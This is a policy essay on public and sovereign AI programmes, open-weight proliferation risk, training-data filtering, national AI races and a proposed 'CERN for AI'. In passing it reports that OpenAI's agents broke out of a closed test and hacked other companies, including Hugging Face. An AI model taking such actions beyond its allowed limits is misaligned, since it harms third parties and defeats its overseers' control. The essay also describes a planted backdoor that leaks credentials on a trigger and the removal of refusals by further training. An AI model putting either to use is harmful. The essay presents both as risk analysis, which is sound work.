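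Cooperatives could instead train models on public supercomputers, as the nonprofit LAION has done in Germany and Italy. By January 2026, people were downloading LAION's model for matching sounds with text 14 million times a month, according to Tan and colleagues. A cooperative could also adapt a published model to its members' needs. Neither approach would let a cooperative set the pace of frontier development or control what the leading companies do.

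### Can governments find the people and the money?

In *A critique of the call for public AI* (October 2024), Glenn Lockwood criticized a Vanderbilt University proposal for the US government to build its own chips, data centers and models. Lockwood, who had worked in government supercomputing before moving to the AI industry, thought the proposal ignored how hard it is to hire and keep experts.

He argues that the government would have to pay top AI researchers more than the president earns, and that even then many would dislike a slow workplace where managers can do little about poor performers. He also argues that funding would be unreliable. When Congress failed to pass a budget during his time in government, his employer, a contractor, kept paying him. In the same situation, an idle data center would waste a great deal of money.

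He calls it "not tractable, full stop" for the government to compete with the largest AI companies in order to study the safety of frontier models. He would rather it worked with them, as it does with the contractors that already run several of its national laboratories. He also doubts that a public supercomputer could finish training a very large model, and says he would love to see one try.

Apertus partly meets Lockwood's challenge. Engineers trained the 70-billion-parameter model on the Swiss supercomputer for months without a major failure, though they first had to fix problems with drivers, storage and memory. But his challenge was a model with a trillion parameters, and the people who trained Apertus worked mostly at universities, which can offer researchers more freedom than a government agency can.

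Schneier and colleagues recommend recruiting technical staff into government and training existing civil servants. That would help an agency judge the products it buys, but it doesn't address Lockwood's point that the newly trained experts could leave for better pay. Tan and colleagues reply that public institutions produced GPS, the internet and the Hubble telescope. They would pay for public AI partly by redirecting what governments already spend on AI products, and would include nonprofits and international partnerships. Lockwood answers that governments innovate best where there is no commercial interest, which fits the Hubble, since no company was trying to hire away its engineers with millions of dollars in stock.

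Later events have given less support to Lockwood's confidence in the companies. He asked when a major technology firm had withheld a critical product from the government over a policy disagreement, and couldn't imagine a successful one doing so. Sixteen months later, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms for using Claude. He also wrote that the AI industry was "not this carefree and reckless", which is harder to believe now that OpenAI's agents have broken out of a closed test and hacked other companies.

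A government probably can't build models as capable as the leading ones on a university budget. A government that spent tens of billions of dollars might, but it would add another competitor to the AI race. Public laboratories with smaller budgets can still build useful models for translation, public services and research.

### Have public models changed what companies do?

So far, the Swiss experience gives little reason to think that commercial developers will copy how public laboratories collect data. The Swiss agency Liip runs ZüriCityGPT, a chatbot that answers questions about city services in Zurich. In 2026 Liip moved the main version to a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and used Apertus 1.5 for a separate open-source version. Josef Kruckenberg, who leads Liip's work on generative AI, told Swissinfo that the agency hadn't used Apertus in client projects because it didn't seem ready.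 If even a Swiss agency that knows Apertus well keeps its main service on OpenAI's model, OpenAI has little reason to copy how Apertus's developers collect their data.

The public option could still work as an example. Martin Jaggi, a professor who helps lead the project, said in EPFL's announcement of the first version, *Apertus*, that the team wanted to provide "a blueprint" for trustworthy AI. Apertus shows that a developer can honor website owners' objections, even retroactively, and lose less than a tenth of its training text. This is evidence against any company that says it can't be done, though the company could reply that Apertus is a weaker model. The example will be more persuasive if a later version catches up.

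Comparing places with and without a public model would give better evidence of whether it changes how private companies behave. If OpenAI or Google offered stronger privacy terms in countries where public agencies had started using a national model, and kept the old terms elsewhere, the public model would be a likely cause. New privacy laws in the same countries could also explain the change, so researchers would have to account for them. They could also look at contracts, for example to see whether companies disclosed more about their training data after losing a customer to a public model.

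To show that public laboratories affect catastrophic risk, researchers would need to find a company that tested a model longer, or held one back, because a public laboratory had done so first. That is very unlikely while companies test for dangerous abilities more extensively than the Swiss team does.

Public institutions could gain influence sooner by developing tests for AI models. AI Singapore helped create SEA-HELM, which assesses models in Filipino, Indonesian, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese, including on safety. A public laboratory could develop tests for weapons knowledge or hacking at far less cost than training a frontier model, and governments could refuse to buy any model that hadn't passed them.

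## Do public models with open weights spread dangerous capabilities?

Public laboratories usually plan to give their models away. The Swiss developers call Apertus "fully open", and OpenEuroLLM has promised to publish its models. Schneier and Sanders hope that the most important models from a nationalized OpenAI or Anthropic would also become open. People who want to do harm could then use these models too.

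### Why public laboratories publish weights

Part of the case for open weights is the principle that taxpayers who paid for a model should be able to use it and build on it. European free-software campaigners make the same argument about government software with the slogan "Public Money? Public Code!"

Publishing a model's weights also makes its users less dependent on suppliers. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared open and closed models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). It says an organisation can run an open model on its own computers without sending data to the developer, and the developer can't later change or withdraw it. That would protect a foreign hospital from restrictions like the one Washington put on Anthropic's Fable 5.

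Public AI advocates also want outsiders to be able to examine the model, but open weights achieve this only in part. Researchers can test a published model as much as they like and study its internal workings. But as Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses* points out, developers of open-weight models commonly keep their training data and code secret. A public laboratory that wants full scrutiny has to publish those too, as the Swiss did.

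### The proliferation objection

A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, ban a user, repair a weak safeguard or switch the model off. AISI objects that a developer who publishes the weights permanently gives up all of these options. Nobody can recall the copies or monitor people who run them on private computers, and users can remove the safeguards because they hold the file that contains them. If the model has dangerous capabilities, AISI says, publication creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

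Strangers can also tamper with a published model and pass it on. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) describes how researchers at ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in one of Alibaba's small Qwen models. A particular trigger made the altered model leak a software project's credentials. Microsoft and NVIDIA advise organisations to check a cryptographic signature, which confirms that a file matches the one the developer published. A public laboratory could easily sign its models. This would protect a town hall from a doctored copy, but it wouldn't stop a criminal from deliberately altering his own.

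Publishing a model adds little danger if criminals can already download a better one. So it is too broad to say, as Guillaume Princen has, that open-weight models carry "more risk by definition". Princen is head of international at Anthropic, which sells access to closed models.

### Compared with what?

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed judging open models by their marginal risk, meaning the danger they add to what people can already do with closed models or older technology. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarizes this method in six steps. For a gang that attacks hospital networks, an analyst might first describe the threat, then estimate how much damage the gang can do without the open model and how well hospitals already defend themselves. Next, the analyst would look for evidence that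 the model would make the gang more dangerous and consider how hard it would be to defend against the added danger. The last step is to state the assumptions and how uncertain they are.

In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues reviewed research on threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons and found too little evidence to say how large the marginal risk from open models was. They also found that researchers who disagreed had often examined different steps in assessing that risk. For example, one researcher might show that a chatbot can explain how a pathogen spreads, while another points out that a textbook explains it equally well. Today's models are far more capable, so the finding is of little use in judging them, but the method of assessing marginal risk step by step still works.

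### How far behind are open models?

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. For each day from January 1 to May 28, its researchers took the best open model available and calculated how recently it would have matched the state of the art, allowing for uncertainty in the scores. When they required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the lag grew to six months. On Epoch's overall capability index, the average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The true gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and companies don't always release their best models.

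AISI tested the hacking ability of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, it did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. In 2025 AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months. A long attempt at such an attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 for the Anthropic models it matched.

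AISI warned that this didn't mean open models would soon repeat the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models made in April. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Kimi K3, a newer model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the simulated attack on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models with their safeguards off. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a well-protected company would be a harder target.

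In October, Epoch estimated the lag in hacking ability at six to seven months, according to a summary in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Epoch and AISI used different tests, so we can't tell from their figures whether the gap is growing.

There is also evidence of actual misuse. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that the security company CrowdStrike found hackers using a DeepSeek model to attack organisations in 14 countries. This shows that hackers find open models useful, but not how much of the damage they could have done without them. An October experiment by Epoch AI gives a better idea of what a recent open model makes possible. GLM-5.3 used security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users to build working attacks on six releases of the browser. Each attack cost roughly $1,000.

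Ding and Anderson say that Z.ai carried out security reviews and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before it published GLM-5.3 in August. Those warnings may have prevented some attacks, but people could still use the published model to find new weaknesses.

### A weak public model and a strong one

Suppose the best open model reaches step 17 of AISI's simulated attack, as Kimi K3 did. A small university laboratory wants to publish the weights of a model that reaches step 5, and a well-funded national laboratory wants to publish the weights of one that reaches step 24.

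The university's model adds almost nothing to the danger. A criminal who wanted help with an attack would download the model that reaches step 17, whether or not the university published its own. Keeping the university's weights secret would deprive schools and researchers of a useful model without protecting anyone. Most public models today, including Apertus, are in roughly this position.

The national laboratory's model would give every attacker in the world seven more steps. Suppose this leads to 20 additional serious attacks a month, and a private company would publish an equally capable model four months later anyway. The laboratory's decision would then cause about 80 serious attacks. If no company would have published such a model, the additional attacks would continue until defenders caught up. For a biological weapon, four months might be too long, because a single successful attack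 could kill a great many people.

The objection would be stronger still if the government nationalized a frontier company and then published its models. That might move attackers from step 17 to step 28.5 in AISI's test at once, so Schneier and Sanders would need to limit their hope for open models to the less dangerous ones.

A laboratory should make the comparison separately for each kind of danger. Many public models serve neglected languages, and a model that is poor at hacking might still be the best free tool for writing convincing propaganda in one of them.

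### DeepSeek's rule

In December 2026 DeepSeek published a policy that uses much the same reasoning. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and classifies each model separately in each area, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes the classification levels.

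| How capable the model is in a risk area | What DeepSeek must do before publishing the weights |
|---|---|
| Below the strongest open model | Nothing further |
| Equal to or above the strongest open model, but below the global frontier | Compare it with DeepSeek's red lines, reduce the risks, test it without safeguards, get explicit approval and consider a staged release |
| At or above the global frontier | Show and record that the remaining risk is well below the red lines |

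DeepSeek can still decide for itself how to apply this rule. An American public laboratory that wanted a stricter check might have to find its own outside testers, because the White House's voluntary reviews reportedly don't yet cover open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

Comparing each new model only with the best open one allows danger to build up in small steps. If ten developers take turns publishing a model that is 5 percent more dangerous than the last, each can truthfully say that it added little, but the tenth model is 63 percent more dangerous than the one they started from. Developers therefore also need a fixed limit that doesn't move when a rival publishes something worse. Red lines can provide one if developers don't keep changing them.

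A public laboratory can also fare worse in this comparison without changing its own plans. China's commerce ministry proposed in October to ban exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, and its draft could also restrict "world-leading" language models abroad. Alibaba has since announced its newest Qwen model without publishing the weights, and Tencent and Moonshot have reduced the hacking abilities of their latest models. If Chinese companies hold back their best work, a public laboratory that keeps publishing could end up with the most dangerous open model despite being well behind the frontier.

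### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

A laboratory might be able to publish a capable model more safely if the model had never learned the most dangerous material. Teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests gives little protection once the model is published, because users can often remove the refusals with a few hundred steps of further training.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested the alternative by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch after removing biology text that could help someone make a weapon. A keyword search flagged documents with at least two suspicious terms, which made up about 8 percent of the main training text. The stricter version of the filter deleted every flagged document. In a more selective version, a small AI model also read the flagged documents in the last part of the training data and kept those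 it judged harmless.

The filtered models did poorly on questions about dangerous biology but matched the unfiltered model on other subjects. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach them the missing material. The models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much training as earlier safeguards could withstand.

Filtering is also cheap. The full run took about a day and a half on 80 chips, which would cost around $7,200 at the rate of $2.50 per chip-hour used earlier for Apertus. Apertus's training text was about 27 times as long, so filtering it at the same rate would cost roughly $200,000, a small addition to a $15 million training run. But the keyword list would have to work in many more languages, and somebody would need to check what it missed.

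Filtering has limits that matter for a public laboratory. The filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. None of the defenses that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood an attacker who both supplied such information and trained the model further. Their models were small, and a much larger one might infer some of the missing facts. Hacking knowledge would be harder to filter out than biological knowledge, because much of what an attacker needs to know is also needed to find and repair flaws in software.

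### Options short of publication

A laboratory that decides not to publish its weights can still achieve some of its public aims.

With hosted access, the model stays on the laboratory's servers and people use it through a website or their own software. The public gets the service it paid for, and a school depends on the laboratory instead of a private company. The laboratory can block harmful requests and withdraw the model if it discovers a serious problem. But monitoring conflicts with the privacy that makes a public chatbot attractive. If the service keeps no record of conversations, the laboratory can't detect that a user has spent three weeks putting together a plan from innocent-looking questions. As a compromise, the laboratory could keep records only for people who ask for sensitive abilities, such as advanced help with hacking, and tell them so.

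In a staged release, the laboratory starts with a small group or a hosted service and later publishes the weights, which gives users full independence. The delay is most useful against hacking, because software companies can use the model to find their own flaws before the weights are public. Anthropic has limited its Mythos Preview model to selected organisations for defensive work. Delay helps less against biological weapons, since a country can't prepare vaccines in a few months for diseases it hasn't identified. The laboratory can't withdraw the weights once it has published them, so the decision to publish should depend on test results rather than a date announced in advance.

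Giving vetted researchers access to a model preserves much of the scrutiny that open weights allow. The American project that lets scientists experiment remotely on large published models could be a template for unpublished ones. Outsiders could examine a model's internal workings while the weights stayed on the laboratory's servers. An independent body should choose the researchers, because a laboratory that picks its own examiners can leave out its harshest critics. Research access by itself would not give schools or businesses the copies of the model they want.

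The laboratory could also publish its training data, code and methods without the weights. Anyone could then check whether it had respected authors' wishes and removed dangerous material, which most open-weight developers don't allow. But people with enough money could use the same information to train a similar model. A cost of $15 million would stop a lone criminal but not a government or a large company. If the methods were better than a rival's, publishing them could spread dangerous capabilities for longer than publishing the weights, because the rival could reuse the methods in its next model.

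| Option | Who can examine the model | Who becomes independent of suppliers | What the laboratory can still control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Anyone can test its answers | Users no longer need a private company, but they need the laboratory | Requests, users and withdrawal |
| Staged release | A few people at first, then everyone | Everyone, after publication | Everything until publication, then nothing |
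| Vetted researchers | Approved researchers, in depth | Nobody | The weights and who studies them |
| Data and methods only | Anyone can examine how the laboratory trained it | Organisations that can afford to train their own | The original model, but not imitations |

### Do closed weights concentrate power?

When weights are closed, whoever controls them decides who may use the model and for what. Kapoor and colleagues count wider distribution of decision-making power among the main benefits of open models. People who distrust governments more than companies make a similar point. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that open models can be "critical to preventing a top-down approach" that lets governments interfere with access to information.

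The best example of open models helping defenders came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and the company used GLM-5.2, an open model, to help defend itself. Philip Rathle, an executive at the software company Neo4j, said Hugging Face used open models because it couldn't get access to frontier models that were capable enough. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more.

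Papadatos, of the AI safety organisation SaferAI, told The Next Web that this was overstated. He thinks the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities", because attackers adapt faster than defenders. A ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can change its systems.

Papadatos has the better argument about the most dangerous models, but Hugging Face still needed help, and it shouldn't have had to depend on what a Chinese company happened to publish. A public laboratory could give defenders hosted access under published rules and let anyone it turned down appeal to an independent body. That would spread the power to decide who gets help without giving attackers the same model. It would work only if the laboratory could approve new users within hours, because a committee would take too long to decide for a company under attack.

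Open weights also distribute power less evenly than they seem to, since a cloud company has the chips to run a large model and a village school doesn't. However, no later government can take back a published model, a protection the public doesn't get from hosted access. Whoever next ran the laboratory would control a closed public model, and that could include a president who wanted to use it against opponents. The laboratory could reduce that danger by placing copies with several universities and regional agencies that the president doesn't control, though each copy would increase the risk of theft.

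## Do national AI programmes feed an international race?

Governments also pay for AI because they don't want to depend on foreign companies. National programmes to secure domestic chips, data centres, models and expertise are called sovereign AI. Some sovereign AI, such as Switzerland's Apertus, is also public AI, which means that public institutions fund it, provide it and are accountable for it. But a government that gives a private company cheap computing power is funding sovereign AI that isn't public if the company owns the model, sets the price and decides who can use it.

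Sovereign AI is easy to sell because it doesn't require a government to create any new form of public control first. The chip company Nvidia can sell chips to a public laboratory or to a telephone company. In February 2024 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a summit of governments in Dubai that every country needs to own the production of its own intelligence. In August 2025 Nvidia said it expected more than $20 billion in sovereign AI revenue that fiscal year.

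*AI Nationalism(s)* (2024), a collection of essays on government AI strategies from the AI Now Institute, a critic of the AI companies, warned that these policies mostly expand private, largely American power "under the banner of democratization". France's main AI company, Mistral, was supposed to reduce Europe's dependence on the United States, but Microsoft bought a minority stake in it in February 2024. In the collection's chapter on Britain, Matt Davies wrote that the country's public supercomputer offered "a fantasy of independence", because Britain still relied on Silicon Valley's money, infrastructure and approach to AI.

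### India

India approved its IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of about $1.25 billion over five years. The mission pays up to 40 percent of the cost of computing power for selected companies. One of them is Sarvam AI, a Bengaluru company focused on Indian languages and domestic customers such as banks and government agencies. Hindustan Times' *Should the government own a piece of AI companies?* reports that the government has allocated Sarvam 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips.

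The government may also become a shareholder in Sarvam. According to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*, the computing subsidy would convert into 1 to 2 percent of the company, which a recent funding round valued at $1.5 billion. The stake would therefore be worth $15 million to $30 million. It would give the public a small claim on any profits and almost no influence over what Sarvam builds.

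Sarvam mainly serves local needs, but Das reports in *Sarvam open to govt owning stake in frontier model firms* that it plans to launch a trillion-parameter model within six months. That wouldn't put it at the frontier, since Moonshot published a model of that size in July 2025. Harish Mehta, a founder of India's software industry association, told Hindustan Times that India has already lost the race to build large language models because the money, chips and researchers are concentrated elsewhere.

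Sarvam has also announced a service that runs other developers' open-weight models, including Chinese ones. In *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan think it is fair to ask why a company with subsidized chips is building a business on foreign models, but they mostly blame the government for backing a few companies without creating an industry around them.

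### The European Union

The EU is paying for computing power and leaving others to build the models. In July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven "AI gigafactories", large data centers for training and running AI. It expects up to €10 billion in EU and national funding to attract at least €20 billion from private investors.

Much of the EU's public money for AI gigafactories is uncertain. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost* reports that the EU would give four medium-sized projects up to €100 million each and three larger ones up to €200 million each in the first phase, or €1 billion in total, and add €4 billion in a second phase. According to Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*, which relays another outlet's reporting, only the first billion is available now,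 and the rest depends on an EU budget for 2028 to 2034 that politicians haven't agreed on.

Groups of companies, investors and public bodies would build and run the gigafactories. Spain's group, for example, includes the national and Catalan governments, the bank Santander, the telephone company Telefónica and the AI company Multiverse Computing, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*. The EU and 18 member states would jointly buy computing time, making the public a large customer as well as, in some cases, a part owner. The Commission has signed letters of intent with the American chip companies AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to supply the hardware.

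The Commission wants the gigafactories to support "advanced frontier AI models", according to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*. Whether they do depends on who rents them. Very few European companies want to rent computing power to train their own models, according to industry experts interviewed by an outlet that Fakti.bg cites. The rules reserve half of each site's capacity for training, but the experts put training at about 30 percent of current demand. A gigafactory could easily end up running chatbots for banks and ministries, which would do little to advance frontier AI.

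Construction hasn't started. The Commission has twice extended the bidding deadline for the larger sites, most recently to December 30, 2026. In ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, called the first delay "very regrettable" but hoped projects could begin within a year.

### South Korea

South Korea has the most direct plan to reach the frontier. In 2025 it started a competition among Korean companies to build a model that performs about 95 percent as well as the world's best. The government lends the contestants chips and eliminates teams in rounds.

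Korea takes independence more seriously than India does. In January 2026 the science ministry eliminated Naver Cloud, an early favorite, from its sovereign AI project because the company had adapted foreign models instead of training its own from scratch, according to The Korea Herald's *LG, SKT, Upstage advance in Korea’s sovereign AI project*. But the judges also care about local use. In August they eliminated Motif Technologies, whose model scored higher on the Artificial Analysis index (a combined measure of AI performance) than any other model from outside the United States and China. The Korea Times' *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (2026) reports that the ministry rated Motif lower than its rivals on usability.

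Motif scored 47 on the index, against 63 for the leader, Claude Opus 5. In January the best Korean model had scored 32 against 51, so Korea had gone from about 63 to 75 percent of the leader's score. But by October, Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung was saying the gap had widened since Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos in April (Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea splits AI push into two tracks*).

The ministry therefore proposed a second, much larger programme, which would invest 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion) in a frontier project starting in March 2027. Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, reports that most of the money would buy 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and that private companies would have to match the state's contribution. In December the National Assembly passed a 2027 budget with 4.6 trillion won for chips, data and training people, according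 to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Science Ministry sets 2027 budget at $22.5B with focus on AI transformation*.

The state would invest in return for equity so that the public could eventually share the profits. The ministry hasn't said how many votes the state would have, or whether it could stop a model's release. The original competition will continue, with more emphasis on models for particular industries.

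| Programme | Public money | Owner | Main aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| IndiaAI Mission's support for Sarvam | Subsidized chips, from a mission budget of about $1.25 billion | Private investors, with a possible state stake of 1 to 2 percent | Local use, with plans for a larger model |
| EU gigafactories | Up to €10 billion, much of it uncertain | Groups of companies and public bodies | Computing power for either purpose |
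| Korean model competition | Use of government chips | The competing companies | Near-frontier performance at first, increasingly local use |
| Korean frontier project | About $3.5 billion | A company or group in which the state would hold equity | The frontier |

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; republished in a journal in 2016) presents a simple mathematical model of how competition could lead to an AI disaster. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so a less capable team can win by taking fewer precautions. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

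A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ. The larger µ is, the more capability matters compared with cutting corners on safety.

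Suppose there are two teams, e and µ are both 1, and neither team knows its own capability or the other's. Both start with a safety level of 0.8. If team A lowers its level to 0.79, its chance of winning rises from 50 percent to about 51 percent. Winning is worth 0.8 to it, so it gains about 0.008. But half the time it would have won anyway, and in those cases its AI is now slightly more dangerous, so it loses 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss, so team A cuts safety, and team B does the same for the same reason.

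The two teams stop at 0.5, where the gain and the loss are equal. The chance of a disaster is then 50 percent. Both teams would be better off if they had agreed on complete safety, since each would still have an even chance of winning, but neither can bring that about alone.

The result changes if the teams know each other's capabilities. Suppose team A has a capability of 0.8 and team B has 0.5. Even with no precautions, B can score only 0.5, so A can choose a safety level of 0.3 and still match it. A does so, and the chance of a disaster is 70 percent. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by enmity, e, up to a maximum of 1. Reducing enmity from 1 to 0.5 would double A's safety level to 0.6, because B would have less to gain from beating A with a more dangerous system.

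Averaging over all the capabilities the teams might have, the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these chances of a disaster when µ is 1:

| | Teams know nothing about capabilities | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Three teams, enmity 1 | 67% | 75% | 75% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Reducing enmity always makes the race safer. Adding a team usually makes it more dangerous, except when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. Then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field.

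In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the race is safest when teams know nothing about capability, because a team that knows it is behind has a reason to gamble and a leader that sees a close rival has a reason to hurry. This result covers only information about capability, not what happens when teams share safety methods or let others check their precautions. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs.

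### What a distant follower can change

Public rankings show roughly where Korea, Europe and India stand, so governments don't enter the race with random capabilities. Their situation is closest to the case where all teams know each other's capabilities, in which only the second-placed team affects the leader's safety level. If a third team joins the example above with a capability of 0.3, team A still chooses a safety level of 0.3. If the third team has a capability of 0.6, it becomes second and A cuts its safety level to 0.2.

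Korea's frontier project is still well short of second place. Even with matching private money, it would have about $7 billion, a tenth of what Anthropic has committed to spend, mostly on computing, within a year. The model suggests such a programme wouldn't affect how carefully Anthropic or OpenAI tests its next system unless it caught up with their closest competitors.

But the model assumes that the race has one winner and that only the winner can cause a disaster. A second or third developer could also lose control of a powerful system, or publish one that criminals misuse. The model also leaves out chips, laws and politics.

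National programmes increase demand for AI chips. In the short run this could slow the leading AI companies slightly, since chips that Nvidia sells to Korea aren't available to OpenAI. Over several years, reliable government orders would encourage manufacturers to expand, and the leading companies could buy much of what the new factories made. Korea's 10,000 chips are too few to matter much, but similar purchases by dozens of governments could.

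A national programme can also turn a government against safety rules. AI Now Institute describes how France, Germany and Italy opposed strict requirements for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act, reportedly at the urging of Mistral and the German company Aleph Alpha. The three governments argued that the rules would make Europe less competitive. They didn't fully succeed, as the final law kept some requirements for these models, with stricter ones for the most powerful. But their opposition shows that a government can start defending its national champion long before the company reaches the frontier.

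The same conflict could affect a treaty, depending on what the treaty limits. If countries agreed not to train any model more capable than today's best, Korea could accept this fairly easily, since Korean companies could catch up while the leaders were held in place. A ban on all large training runs would keep Korea behind permanently, just after it had spent billions trying to catch up. A country without a programme would have less to lose from either agreement.

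National programmes could also give leading AI developers an excuse to hurry. The AI Now Institute already accuses American companies of using the race with China as an excuse, and a growing list of national projects would make that excuse more convincing, even if most of the projects were years behind. Susan Aaronson, who studies technology policy, warns that AI nationalism could alienate allies and lead countries to adopt policies that benefit themselves at others' expense (*The Age of AI Nationalism and its Effects*).

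### Can middle powers bargain for restraint?

The opposing view is that countries such as Canada, South Korea and the members of the EU need their own AI capacity before anyone will listen to them. In Davos in January 2026, Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney urged middle powers to act together so they wouldn't have to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers" (dominant states and giant cloud companies). Ryu has also presented South Korea as a possible alternative to the United States and China, according to UDN's *韓國自主AI模型3團隊晉級 拚美中以外替代選項*.

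A country that relies on American models for its hospitals and tax office can't easily threaten to ban them. If it had its own models, it could insist that foreign companies pass a safety test before selling to its citizens, and could manage without them if they refused. It would also have engineers who understood how developers train these models and could help check whether other countries were obeying an international agreement.

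Neither advantage requires a frontier model. A slightly older one is good enough for most public services, and Britain's AI Security Institute has become skilled at testing frontier models without training any. Middle powers also have a stronger source of influence in the supply chain. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix make most of the specialized memory that AI chips use.

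*How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2025 paper by Alex Amadori and colleagues, proposes using this kind of economic power. Under its plan, a group of countries would agree not to develop superintelligence and would restrict trade with countries outside the agreement, to slow them down and persuade them to join. This would be expensive for the members. If Korea joined, it would lose export income, and the United States could retaliate by withholding the Nvidia chips that Korea's frontier project needs. The project could therefore weaken Korea's bargaining position by making it more dependent on American chips.

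A national programme is more likely to support restraint if the government decides in advance what it would trade away. Korea could, for example, make each new investment in its frontier project depend on independent safety tests, and promise to accept a cap on capabilities if the leading countries did too. The ministry has announced no such conditions. Middle powers could also run one laboratory together instead of each adding another competitor.

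### Has anyone sped up because of these programmes?

Nothing in the public accounts of the Indian, European and Korean programmes shows that a leading developer shortened its tests or moved up a release in response. Companies rarely explain such decisions, so it could have happened without being reported. But it would be surprising, because Europe hasn't started building its gigafactories and Sarvam is only now planning a model as large as the one Moonshot published in 2025.

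In Korea, the influence ran in the opposite direction, and an American company's progress helped persuade the government to spend billions of dollars trying to catch up. Officials say that Mythos convinced them and Korean companies that the competition for advanced AI had entered a new phase. After consulting about ten experts from major AI companies in May and June, the ministry concluded that it needed to invest on an entirely different scale.

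The clearest example of a leading developer reacting to a foreign competitor is OpenAI's response to DeepSeek, a Chinese company much closer to the frontier. After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Sam Altman called it "invigorating to have a new competitor" and said that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". A Chinese hedge fund financed DeepSeek, so OpenAI wasn't responding to a national programme, but its reaction suggests what it might do if a state-backed laboratory came that close.

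## Would an international public laboratory reduce the risk?

Countries could pay for an AI laboratory together instead of each funding its own programme. Supporters often call this a "CERN for AI", after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, but they use the name for very different institutions. Some want a shared research centre to help Europe compete with American and Chinese companies. Others want laboratories devoted to safety, and a few want a single body that alone could build the most advanced systems. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) identified five concepts for such a laboratory and found no agreement on its purpose.

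### What CERN does

About two dozen member states fund CERN, which has operated since 1954. According to Chatham House, it has mainly provided physicists with equipment that would otherwise be prohibitively expensive, above all the Large Hadron Collider. Frontier AI is also too expensive for most universities and many countries, so the comparison with CERN works well on cost.

The comparison with CERN works less well when it comes to handling results. CERN's founding convention keeps it out of military work and requires it to publish its findings. Publishing is easy when the finding is the mass of a particle, which nobody can sell or use in an attack. CERN's most valuable invention, the World Wide Web, began as a tool for physicists, and CERN gave it away. A laboratory that built a frontier model would have to decide whether to sell it, keep it secret or share it with its members' armies.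 CERN has also never needed to stop anyone else from building a collider, because a rival collider would not endanger anyone.

CERN's own AI work avoids these problems. CNA's *CERN and Mistral partner to build Flare* reports that in October 2026 CERN and the French company Mistral announced a model for collider physics. They plan to train it on billions of simulated particle collisions instead of text.

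### A research center for Europe

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, promised a CERN for AI in July 2024. The most detailed design is *Building CERN for AI*, which the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, published in early 2025.

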